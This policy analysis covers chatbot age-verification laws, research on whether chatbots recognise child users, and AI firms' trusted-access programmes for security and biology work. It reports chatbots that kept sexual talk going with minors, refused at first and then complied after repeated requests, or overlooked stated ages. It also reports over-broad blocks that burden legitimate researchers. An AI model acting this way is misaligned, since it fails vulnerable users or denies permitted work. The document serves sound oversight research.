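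An operator may provide these features only if two conditions hold. The user must not be a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, and the operator must have used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't one. An unchecked 15-year-old is not a covered minor, because the operator doesn't know their age. But the features must stay off for them, and for every unchecked adult, because the operator hasn't made the required determination.

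The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version of the bill, that an actual-knowledge standard conflicts with a duty to check everybody. The two can be reconciled. If a permitted check wrongly clears a 15-year-old, the operator is probably not in breach until it learns the truth, for example when the user mentions being in ninth grade. On this reading, the knowledge standard protects operators that checked properly, but not those that never checked.

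The permitted methods of checking age are those in New York's social media rules, so the same error limits should apply to chatbots. The social media rules are due to take effect more than three weeks after the chatbot law. Until they do, an operator must offer more than one reasonable method, including at least one that either does not rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous. The operator can accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

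The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify whether each message is a separate violation. If a court decided that it was, the penalties for a thousand flattering replies could reach $25 million.

### California: check ages or protect everyone

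California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which includes any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it, Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

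The bill's text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, lets operators either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone.

The operator of a chatbot app determines age mostly by requesting the age signal from the user's phone. When the signal cannot establish an age, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules accept facial estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration. The phone's signal relies on an age typed in during setup, so a 14-year-old who entered a false birthdate could pass as an adult in the app but might need to pass a face scan to use the same chatbot in a browser.

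If an operator admits children, four default settings apply to them, and only a parent can change these:

- The chatbot does not use past conversations in new ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- One continuous session lasts at most an hour.
- Total use is at most two hours a day.

The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and giving excessive praise. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

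An operator that bars children avoids nearly all of this. It only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. That gives companies a reason to exclude teenagers instead of building a safer product for them.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm and their parents can also sue. Operators with annual revenue of $500 million or more need an independent safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Smaller operators are exempt until 2032.

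The main protections begin on 1 July 2027, but the section that deletes SB 243's duties to known minors has no delayed start, so it seems to take effect on 1 January 2027. For the six months in between, California's chatbot statutes would require less for known minors than they did in 2026.

### Other laws and proposals

Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. LaCasse counted 12 states that had passed a consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026. Under many of these laws, the protections for minors apply only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, the user's age.

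The British government plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Other chatbots could admit children but could not offer them features that enable sexually explicit conversation or sexual role-play. *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), the technology department's response to a public consultation, added compulsory breaks for all users under 18. Regulations will define which chatbots these rules cover.

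Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called the restricted features "intimate functionalities", according to *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS. Critics warned that a ban on primarily sexual chatbots could miss a companion app that makes a teenager emotionally dependent without any sexual content. The Uehiro Oxford Institute also questions the age limit, since a British 17-year-old may legally have sex but could not role-play a romance with a chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because a company can design a chatbot to hold a teenager's attention for hours, a risk the age of consent was never meant to address.

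Australia's codes on age-restricted material give operators of companion chatbots a choice like California's, but only for sexually explicit material.

The GUARD Act was still a proposal in the US Congress on 25 August 2026, according to Chen (2026), writing for Persona, a company that sells age checks. A Senate Judiciary Committee text, apparently an amendment to the bill, defines a chatbot as broadly as New York does. Its definition covers any service that accepts open-ended input and gives responses that are "not fully predetermined", unless the service is limited to a narrow purpose.

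### Users whose age the company does not know

The rule for users whose age is unknown can matter more than the accuracy of the age check. Suppose 1,000 minors and 1,000 adults use a chatbot. In each group, 600 people take an age check that classifies 95% of them correctly, and 400 skip it.

| Settings for unchecked users | Minors with restricted settings | Adults with restricted settings |
|---|---|---|
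| Adult | 570 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Restricted | 970 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 |

Improving the age check from 95% to 99% accuracy would protect only 24 more minors. Changing the default would protect 400 more minors but also restrict 400 more adults.

How much those adults lose depends on the law. Take a 60-year-old who lives alone, has arthritis, and refuses on principle to show a company a face or a document:

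| Rule | What the adult gets without a check |
|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The ordinary chatbot |
| New York's law | A chatbot without the twelve features |
| California's SB 1119, if the operator protects everyone | A chatbot with no memory of past conversations and a limit of two hours a day |
| California's SB 1119, if the operator bars children | Probably no access |
| British plans | The chatbot without sexually explicit features |

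In New York, the chatbot could not use what this person told it about arthritis the day before, or ask unprompted how they were feeling. In California, a company that applied the protections to everyone could not lift the time limit until it actually knew the user was an adult. The British plan would affect this adult least, because it restricts only features they may never have wanted, but it would also do the least for a lonely 14-year-old who has come to depend on a chatbot.

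Most adults might accept the restricted version. DSIT cites an Ofcom experiment on a mock social media platform in which 95% of participants, adults included, still had the default safety settings at the end. Those participants could change a setting without proving their age, whereas a chatbot user would have to take an age check first. People may behave differently on a real platform, but the result suggests that many adults will end up using whatever version the law prescribes for users of unknown age.

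Restricting features creates less pressure to cheat than refusing entry. In slides from February 2026, Rescorla and colleagues distinguish safer defaults, such as limits on night-time notifications, from blocking, and point out that users may have less incentive to get around a default that does not make the service worse for them. This applies to turning off notifications but not to removing a chatbot's memory, because both teenagers and adults would notice the loss every day.

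*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that age verification and bans cut children off from a technology's benefits instead of targeting its risks. This objection is strong against a law that pushes companies to exclude teenagers. It is weaker against New York's law, which targets particular features, though it makes adults prove their age to get those features back.

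### How AI companies judge age

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. On 16 September the company announced new parental controls and a system to predict users' ages, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

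OpenAI said in January 2026 that its system infers a user's age from how long the account has existed, when and how it is used, and the age the user gave. Behavioural models on social media use the same approach, known as age inference. If the system judges that a user is a minor, it restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. An adult misclassified as a minor can have the restrictions removed by taking a selfie check.

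Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, also estimates ages internally, but in October 2025 it went further and barred minors. CMS reports that smaller developers then set up services, advertised on social media, for the teenagers who had lost access. These services are quick to build, cheap to run and generally much less safe.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither company had explained its age estimation in detail by February 2026. Without published error rates for each age, outsiders can't tell how many 17-year-olds are classified as adults or how many 19-year-olds get the teenage version.

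Users' accounts describe both kinds of failure. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes one user's account of a companion chatbot that continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. Another user left a service rather than verify their face. Such accounts cannot show how common either problem is, but the first shows that having a user's age does not by itself change what a model does.

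### Whether chatbots recognise children and act on it

Figueira and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated conversations, with the simulated user posing as a child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11 in 720 of them.

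The researchers wrote explicit messages, which disclosed the user's age, birthday or school year, and implicit ones, which only hinted at it. An implicit message might contain a sum from the second-grade curriculum or a question about a cartoon, in spelling typical of the child's age. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end, they asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot had stopped serving the child.

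| What the chatbot had to go on | Correctly guessed under 13 |
|---|---|
| One explicit message | 93% of 300 guesses |
| One implicit message | 19% of 360 guesses |
| Six implicit messages in one conversation | 42% of 60 guesses |

With six hints, the chatbots recognised the 5-year-old in 10 of 15 conversations but the 11-year-old in only one of 15, a difference that the average obscures. Misspellings and mentions of cartoons reveal a small child, while an 11-year-old's question about cells could come from a teenager.

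No chatbot blocked a child in any of the 720 conversations, even after correctly stating the child's age. In two conversations, a chatbot suggested that the child should have a trusted adult nearby or available to talk to. Failing to act on a child's age was therefore a much bigger problem than failing to recognise it after the child had given it.

Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance" because the chatbots guessed the ages of teenagers and adults more readily than those of children. In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly calculated that a user born in 2020 was 5, then insisted that the user was 16. There are more innocent explanations. A chatbot that assumes its users are adults unless it has strong evidence otherwise would also do well on adults and badly on children, and language models make arithmetic mistakes.

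The researchers did not log in, so the study also leaves out the systems that matter most for the new laws, those that predict age from an account's history. They wrote the children's messages themselves and focused on children under 13, whereas the laws in New York and California protect everyone under 18.

The study shows that acting on a child's age is technically easy. The researchers instructed a Gemini model to track the user's likely age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of 60 conversations in which a child stated their age, and six of 72 in which the child gave a single hint. Continuing after a single hint is sensible, because many adults also ask about things like cartoons.

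A company that builds such a system has to be careful how it asks the model about age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) warns that a model's yes-or-no answer about age may not match the age it estimates when asked directly. A model could estimate that a speaker is 16 and still answer "no" when asked whether the speaker is a minor.

The response should also depend on how good the evidence is. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) presents a system that infers from a conversation whether the user is a minor, and advises against taking high-stakes automatic action based on the system's output alone. In uncertain cases, a person should review the decision and the user should be able to appeal it.

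### Protection requires two successes

A minor is protected only if the company gives them the restricted settings and the model keeps to those settings. If 95% of minors get the restricted settings and the model keeps to them in 90% of risky exchanges, the model handles about 86% of minors' risky exchanges as required (0.95 × 0.90). This assumes that all minors have risky exchanges equally often and that the model mishandles all such exchanges under the adult settings.

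In this example, the model is the weaker part. Giving the restricted settings to 99% of minors would raise the result only to 89%, while a model that followed them 99% of the time would raise it to 94%.

The true figure could be lower, because teenagers who pass as adults may be the ones who most want restricted material. If the 5% whom the check misses account for a fifth of all risky exchanges, it falls to 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. At least one failure also becomes more likely as a teenager has more risky exchanges. If the model's mistakes are independent, the chance that it handles ten such exchanges properly with a correctly identified teenager is 35% (0.9¹⁰).

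Current models may not reach a 90% success rate. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots on conversations about adolescents' mental health, with and without a "teen-aware" prompt. Without the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 failed between 25% and 44% of the time across three sets of ratings, and Gemini 4 Argon failed between 53% and 71%. These rates are higher than typical conversations would produce, because the researchers counted the worst rating when a scenario had several branches. The ratings also measure good practice in mental health conversations, not compliance with either state's law.

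Still, if a model handled only half of risky exchanges properly, even a perfect age check would protect teenagers in only half of them. Three of the transcripts show a chatbot that refused at first but complied after repeated requests, so testing each question only once would miss some failures.

Testers have to search for such conversations because they are rare. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* quotes OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 such users, too few to measure how well the model responds.

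### Flattery is harder to test than age

A tester can look up a person's true age on a document, but there is no such record of whether a chatbot's reply is flattery. If a 15-year-old shares a poem and the chatbot calls one line "lovely", one reader may see encouragement and another flattery.

New York restricts "flattery or sycophancy" at any point in a conversation but doesn't define either word. California requires operators only to take reasonable measures against praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". A single gushing reply could breach New York's law, while a California operator could defend itself by showing that it had trained and tested its model to avoid such replies. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that New York's law leaves it "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited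 behavior begins".

Before measuring how often a chatbot flatters, a tester should find out whether human judges agree on what flattery is. Suppose two judges each label 20 of 100 replies as flattering, and their labels match on 80 replies. That sounds good, but two people who labelled 20% of replies at random would match on about 68 (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the matches expected by chance:

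kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these judges agree only loosely on what counts as flattery. In Figueira and colleagues' study, two people labelling the chatbots' replies reached a kappa of 0.93, but they were recording concrete things, such as the age a chatbot guessed, whether it blocked the user, and whether it used emojis or slang.

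Regulators could define flattery more concretely by using a comparison test. A tester could submit the same mediocre poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the chatbot consistently praises the poem more when it is presented as the user's, it is adjusting its judgement to please. This test would miss a chatbot that overpraises everyone's poems.

An auditor can test most of California's default settings without such interpretation, for example by leaving a chatbot open for an hour to see whether the session ends, or by checking whether it recalls last week's conversation. New York's twelve-hour limit on personal information is almost as easy to test, but the auditor must decide what counts as "personal to the user".

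Companies facing large penalties for a vague offence are likely to be cautious. A model that never praised anyone would satisfy New York's rule on flattery, but it would be a poor tutor for a discouraged 13-year-old. Adults who hadn't verified their age would get the same cold replies.

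## AI access that depends on identity, qualifications or purpose

The chatbot laws base their requirements on one fact, the user's age. In cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI and Anthropic vary what their models will do according to the user's identity, demonstrated expertise and intended use. Both run trusted access programmes, which relax some restrictions for users who pass a check.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is only for vetted users.

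### What users get without approval

Automated classifiers check every request to Fable. If someone asks it to build an exploit, the request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that these blocks are deliberately broad. They also cover many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design, so the company advises against using Fable for professional biology.

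Broad blocks affect many people who have no interest in weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology-related switches by about 85%, mainly to spare people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Users didn't have to prove their identity to benefit. A more precise classifier can sometimes replace a check on the user, though it can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same request.

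### Who can apply

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two. Several of these tiers cover penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real |
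| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Much the same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research into flaws |

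For Anthropic's Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't ask for proof of expertise at this tier. Organisations also give their registration number and state that they have certain security measures. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that makes it harder for a thief to use the account.

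Red Team Access requires evidence of competence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify by showing that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

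A skilled and honest firm could still fail to qualify for access because of the country it works in. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Even so, access has widened quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations in June. By October, individuals with a paid plan could apply for access.

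### What changes after approval, and what stays

Approval relaxes the safeguards in only one field. Anthropic's usual biology safeguards still apply to a user it has approved for cybersecurity, and every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI's users also have to turn on Daybreak, which is off by default.

The Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has the Daybreak Red tier. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a freelance researcher who passes OpenAI's identity check still faces the standard safeguards on Astra.

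Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of a set of advanced offensive requests, and the version for Blue users responded to 2%. These figures suggest that an attacker wrongly approved for Blue would have received little help with such requests. They don't show how much Blue helps defenders, because it isn't meant for offensive work.

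Providers also continue to monitor users they have approved. By default, Anthropic keeps these users' data and has people review what its automated systems flag, though organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. Daybreak approval doesn't exempt users from OpenAI's data retention.

### Biology programmes

In biology, the companies rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations, and their research purpose must be consistent with their institutional mission. A vaccine company that wants to design vaccines would easily meet this requirement. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who oversees access. Approved organisations must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

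OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

In August 2026, Anthropic offered a plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories, open to lab heads whose position it had verified. Biologists and chemists on the plan still could not use Fable or Mythos for their research. Anthropic was developing a separate programme with the US government for access to its strongest biology capabilities, and had enrolled the first participants.

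### Government proposals to identify customers

These checks are company policy, and the most direct US proposal to require customer identification concerns cloud computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud providers run "know your customer" checks like those banks use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains that providers would have to identify foreign customers and report some transactions that could be used to train large AI models. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal would identify a company that rents computers to train a model, but not a person who uses the finished model.

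Recent federal bills mostly concern other duties:

- The draft Great American AI Act covers transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Customer identification is not among the main duties it lists, and the text is only a discussion draft.
- The Secure AI Act, a Senate bill, would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It concerns what the government can inspect, not who the customers are.
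- The GUARD Act, also still a bill when last reported in August 2026, comes closest to a check on every user. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* describes a requirement to prove one's age before using almost any chatbot. Many people would do so with an identity document, but the law would need only their age.

The US government already influences access without such a law. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market temporarily. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this turned a voluntary arrangement into a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. The government also helps review Specialized Access applicants, which supports the argument because rejected organisations have no published legal standard to appeal to.

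### Five kinds of fact about a user

A safeguard can depend on age, identity, qualification, purpose or distress. The evidence for them gets weaker in roughly that order.

| Fact | Best evidence | How it can change | How to audit the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Official record of date of birth | Predictably, with each birthday | Test people of known age |
| Identity | Photo ID matched to a live face | Rarely, but someone else may use the account | Test known people and forged documents |
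| Qualification | Register, licence or certificate | It can lapse, or the holder can change jobs | Ask the body that issued it |
| Purpose | Written authorisation, plans, past conduct | From one request to the next | Contact the system's owner, and sample the work afterwards |
| Distress | What the user writes | Within minutes | Have clinicians label conversations |

Age is the easiest of these to check privately. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail from its age check and never sees the user's document. An identity check needs the personal details, because a company that wants to keep a banned user out has to recognise that person next time. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona, an outside firm, holds the ID and selfie, but that Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example during an appeal. The anonymous proofs described for age checks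 would defeat much of the purpose of an identity check.

Qualifications can be checked against records, but there is no worldwide register of security testers. Two of the accreditations Anthropic accepts, CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO, belong to British and American government schemes. An equally good tester elsewhere may have no comparable accreditation. Anthropic partly corrects for this by accepting public credit for finding a flaw, which a self-taught researcher in any country can earn. It prefers evidence it can confirm with a public source and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots.

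OpenAI calls its cyber programme an "identity and trust-based framework", and trusting someone involves predicting what they will do. Its policy prohibits security work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. A rule based on authorisation is far easier to enforce than one based on motive. A hospital that hires a tester signs a contract listing the systems to test, and an auditor can phone the hospital to check. No register records people's intentions, and malicious intent is undocumented unless the person writes it down.

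No document proves distress either, and asking for one would be cruel. A model has to infer distress from the conversation, and even clinicians who read the same messages may disagree about whether the writer is in danger, so an audit faces the same difficulty as one for flattery. A user who was desperate on Tuesday may no longer be by Friday, so a lasting label on the account would often be wrong, and a leak would expose very sensitive information.

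### Why a 99% accurate check fails for rare cases

Suppose a service has a million users and a check that classifies 99% of its targets and 99% of everyone else correctly. About 95% of its flags would be correct if the targets were minors and made up 15% of users, but nearly all would be wrong if the targets were 100 malicious users.

| | Looking for minors | Looking for malicious users |
|---|---|---|
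| People it should flag | 150,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 148,500 | 99 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8,500 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 1% |

The check catches 99% of its targets in both columns. The results differ because wrongly flagging even 1% of 999,900 innocent people produces about 10,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 10,000.

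Distress falls between the two. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be 1,500 people in a million users. The same check would flag 1,485 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 others, so about 13% of its flags would be correct. That is accurate enough to justify showing a helpline number, but not calling the police.

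Anthropic's response to a suspicious request also remains workable with a high rate of false alarms, because switching to a weaker model inconveniences an innocent user fairly little. Demanding ID is a greater burden. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that from July the company could ask for ID from a small number of users whose accounts it had flagged, as part of an appeal. If those flags were meant to detect something as rare as the malicious users in the table, 99 of every 100 people asked for ID would be innocent. Checking their ID wouldn't show which of them were innocent, because it confirms identity but not intent.

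False alarms also add up when a classifier checks each request separately. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 50 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Trusted access reduces the problem by checking only the users who apply for it. Suppose the service restricts exploit development for everyone and 10,000 of the million users apply for an exemption, including all 100 malicious ones. A check that is right 99% of the time refuses 99 malicious applicants and 99 honest ones, so half of its refusals are correct. The other 990,000 users never face the check, but they can use only the restricted model.

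The 99% figure is generous. A company can test an age check on people whose ages it knows, but it has no comparable group whose intentions it knows. It can hire testers to play attackers, but they may behave quite differently from real ones.

### A student learning security

Suppose a 19-year-old is teaching herself to find flaws in software. She can prove her age and identity with a passport, but not with a student card, because Anthropic's identity check rejects those. She is still working towards a qualification, so she has none to show. Her purpose is harmless, but her own description is the only evidence of it.

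The ordinary models will help her review code and fix known flaws. She might also get Defense Access, particularly if she already takes part in bug bounty programs. She cannot apply on her own for the tiers that cover exploit development, and if she were 17, OpenAI would not accept her for Daybreak at all.

A university could vouch for a student. OpenAI's biology terms allow scientific education supervised by an institution, so a student can rely on a supervisor's standing. Anthropic's Red Team Access is a poor fit for a class because an organisation may add only members of the team named in its application and has at most 75 places. Excluding students prevents some misuse, but it also makes it harder for them to become the professionals the programme is for.

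### A qualified person with harmful aims

An experienced tester at an accredited firm might want revenge on a former employer. His passport and certificates are genuine, so the programme could check every available fact correctly and still give an attacker better tools. Even a perfectly accurate identity check would not prevent this.

If a qualified user has malicious intent, his qualification could increase the risk, because he knows how to use the model's output. Background checks, which Red Team Access requires, help only if his past contains warning signs. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but he has no reason to state his.

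Once a security tester has passed the identity and qualification checks, only his conduct can show that he is misusing his access. A reviewer may notice that he is working on a system that no client has asked his firm to test. If each test must be authorised, the reviewer can compare his work with the authorisations. Knowing his real name also lets the AI company ban him and the police find him, which may deter him if he expects it. An age check needs no such follow-up, because a user can't misuse his age as a tester can misuse his credentials.

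### An approved company with a shared account

A company can pass every check and then let the wrong person use its access. The original decision to approve the company was correct, but it doesn't apply to the person now using the AI.

Both companies limit this through contracts and technical controls. OpenAI prohibits resale and any use by outside customers. Under its terms for approved companies, if someone uses a company's approved credentials in breach of the agreement, OpenAI can recover from that company what it has to pay third parties. The usual limits on the company's liability don't apply. This gives the company a financial reason to monitor its staff.

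Anthropic limits the number of seats in its two higher tiers. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the limit, all the organisation's workspaces lose the extra access until the number comes down. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. With Defense Access, a firm can also apply to offer a defensive product that clients use themselves, as long as they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In the lowest tier, access on a Team plan covers every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

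Long-lived passwords for software, known as API keys, are a particular weakness because anyone who copies one can use it. Defense Access requires keys to expire within seven days and will ban them from 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends instead that a program prove where it is running and receive a short-lived credential.

AI agents make it harder to say who the user is. An agent that tests a company's network overnight has no age, passport or professional certificate of its own and relies on the company's approval. Its purpose comes from its instructions, some of which may come from files or web pages that nobody at the company wrote. Anthropic's checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can be triggered by such text as well as by what a person types.

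A short-lived credential can identify the program that made a request, but not the person who told it to, so the company needs its own log linking each of the agent's runs to the employee who started it and to the written permission for the test. An auditor could then pick 50 runs at random and ask the owners of the tested systems whether they had agreed to the tests.

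## Whether the case for age mandates extends to other AI safeguards

The argument for requiring AI companies to use user-level safeguards has five premises:

1. The company can establish the relevant fact about the user accurately enough.
2. The errors cost less than the harm avoided.
3. The AI then behaves as required.
4. People who are refused cannot easily get the same capability elsewhere.
5. A regulator can tell whether it works.

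The argument needs all five, because a failure at any one of them can undo the rest.

### Establishing the fact

A company can usually meet the first premise for age by combining age-estimation software with a fallback check. Face scans alone let through many teenagers who are close to the age limit, but documents and bank records resolve most doubtful cases. A chatbot company also has evidence that a pornography site lacks, because users mention school, jobs and children in conversation.

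Published accuracy figures can make the task look easier than it is. ITIF cites a positive rate of 99.3% for Yoti's software on 13- to 17-year-olds but doesn't give the cut-off age. In the Australian trial, the same company's software accepted 25% of 17-year-olds when the cut-off was 18, so the 99.3% probably comes from a much higher cut-off. Researchers have also paid less attention to errors than to other questions. Of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 52 discussed rights and access, but only 25 discussed accuracy, error and fairness.

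Purpose is harder to establish, so a law would have to rely on a recorded fact, such as the system owner's permission for a security test. That would exclude honest people who have no such record. Age checks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID and 34.5 million have no up-to-date one. A service can offer those people a face scan instead, but it has no comparable alternative for a self-taught researcher who has only her word as evidence of her purpose.

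### What the errors cost

How sure a company needs to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a user is eligible, given everything the company knows. If it allows access, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false acceptance. If it refuses, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false rejection. Allowing access is the better choice when the first cost is no larger than the second, which rearranges to:

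allow access if *p* ≥ cost of false acceptance ÷ (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this rule for any decision between two classes. The rule can justify refusing someone who is probably eligible. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank may be right to block even if it is probably legitimate.

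| Cost of a false acceptance compared with a false rejection | Calculation | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| 99 to 1 | 99 ÷ 100 | 99% |
| 9,999 to 1 | 9,999 ÷ 10,000 | 99.99% |

Whether an age check reaches the required probability depends on both its accuracy and the share of users who are minors. Suppose 15% of a chatbot's users are minors, and the check accepts 95% of adults and 5% of minors. Out of 1,000 users, it accepts about 808 adults and 7 or 8 minors, so a user who passes is 99.1% likely to be an adult. That is above the 90% required at a cost ratio of 9 to 1, but well short of the 99.99% required at 9,999 to 1. To reach 99.99% while accepting the same number of adults, the check could accept only about one minor in 1,900.

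New York's rules for social media feeds let an age check misclassify up to 15% of 17-year-olds as adults. That may be tolerable because the harm is spread over many people. If the adult feed does a little harm to each 17-year-old who gets it, a check that stops 85% of 17-year-olds from getting it prevents roughly 85% of the harm.

The same limit would be reckless for access to a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because one successful attacker could cause most of the damage. If ten attackers apply and each has a 15% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. With a 1% limit, that chance is still about 10%.

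Even a very accurate check may not be good enough at a ratio of 9,999 to 1. In the earlier example of a trusted access programme, 100 of 10,000 applicants were malicious and the check was right 99% of the time. It would approve 9,801 honest applicants and one malicious one, which falls just short of 9,999 to 1. If the company applied that ratio and had no better evidence, it would have to refuse every applicant.

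The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does. There is no agreed figure for the harm that romantic role-play does to a 15-year-old, and there have been too few AI-assisted disasters to calculate an average. Changing the ratio from 9 to 99 raises the required probability from 90% to 99%, which could mean requiring a passport instead of a face scan.

Any limit on errors implies some view of how bad those errors are. A regulator that states how much worse it considers one kind of error than another gives parents, adult users and companies something specific to dispute. The rule is less helpful for catastrophes, where reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

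Correct refusals can also do harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user who wrote that many teenagers turn to companion apps "for comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". Ling and Sheng's full version of the rule accounts for this by subtracting the harm of a correct refusal from the harm of a false acceptance. Suppose wrongly admitting a teenager does 9 units of harm, wrongly refusing an adult does 1, and correctly refusing a teenager does 4 because the teenager loses a source of support. The net harm of a false acceptance is then 5 units, and the required probability falls from 90% to 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

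### Whether the AI does what the rule requires

An AI model may follow a rule in one conversation and break it in the next, whereas a pornography site that refuses a visitor stays closed to that visitor.

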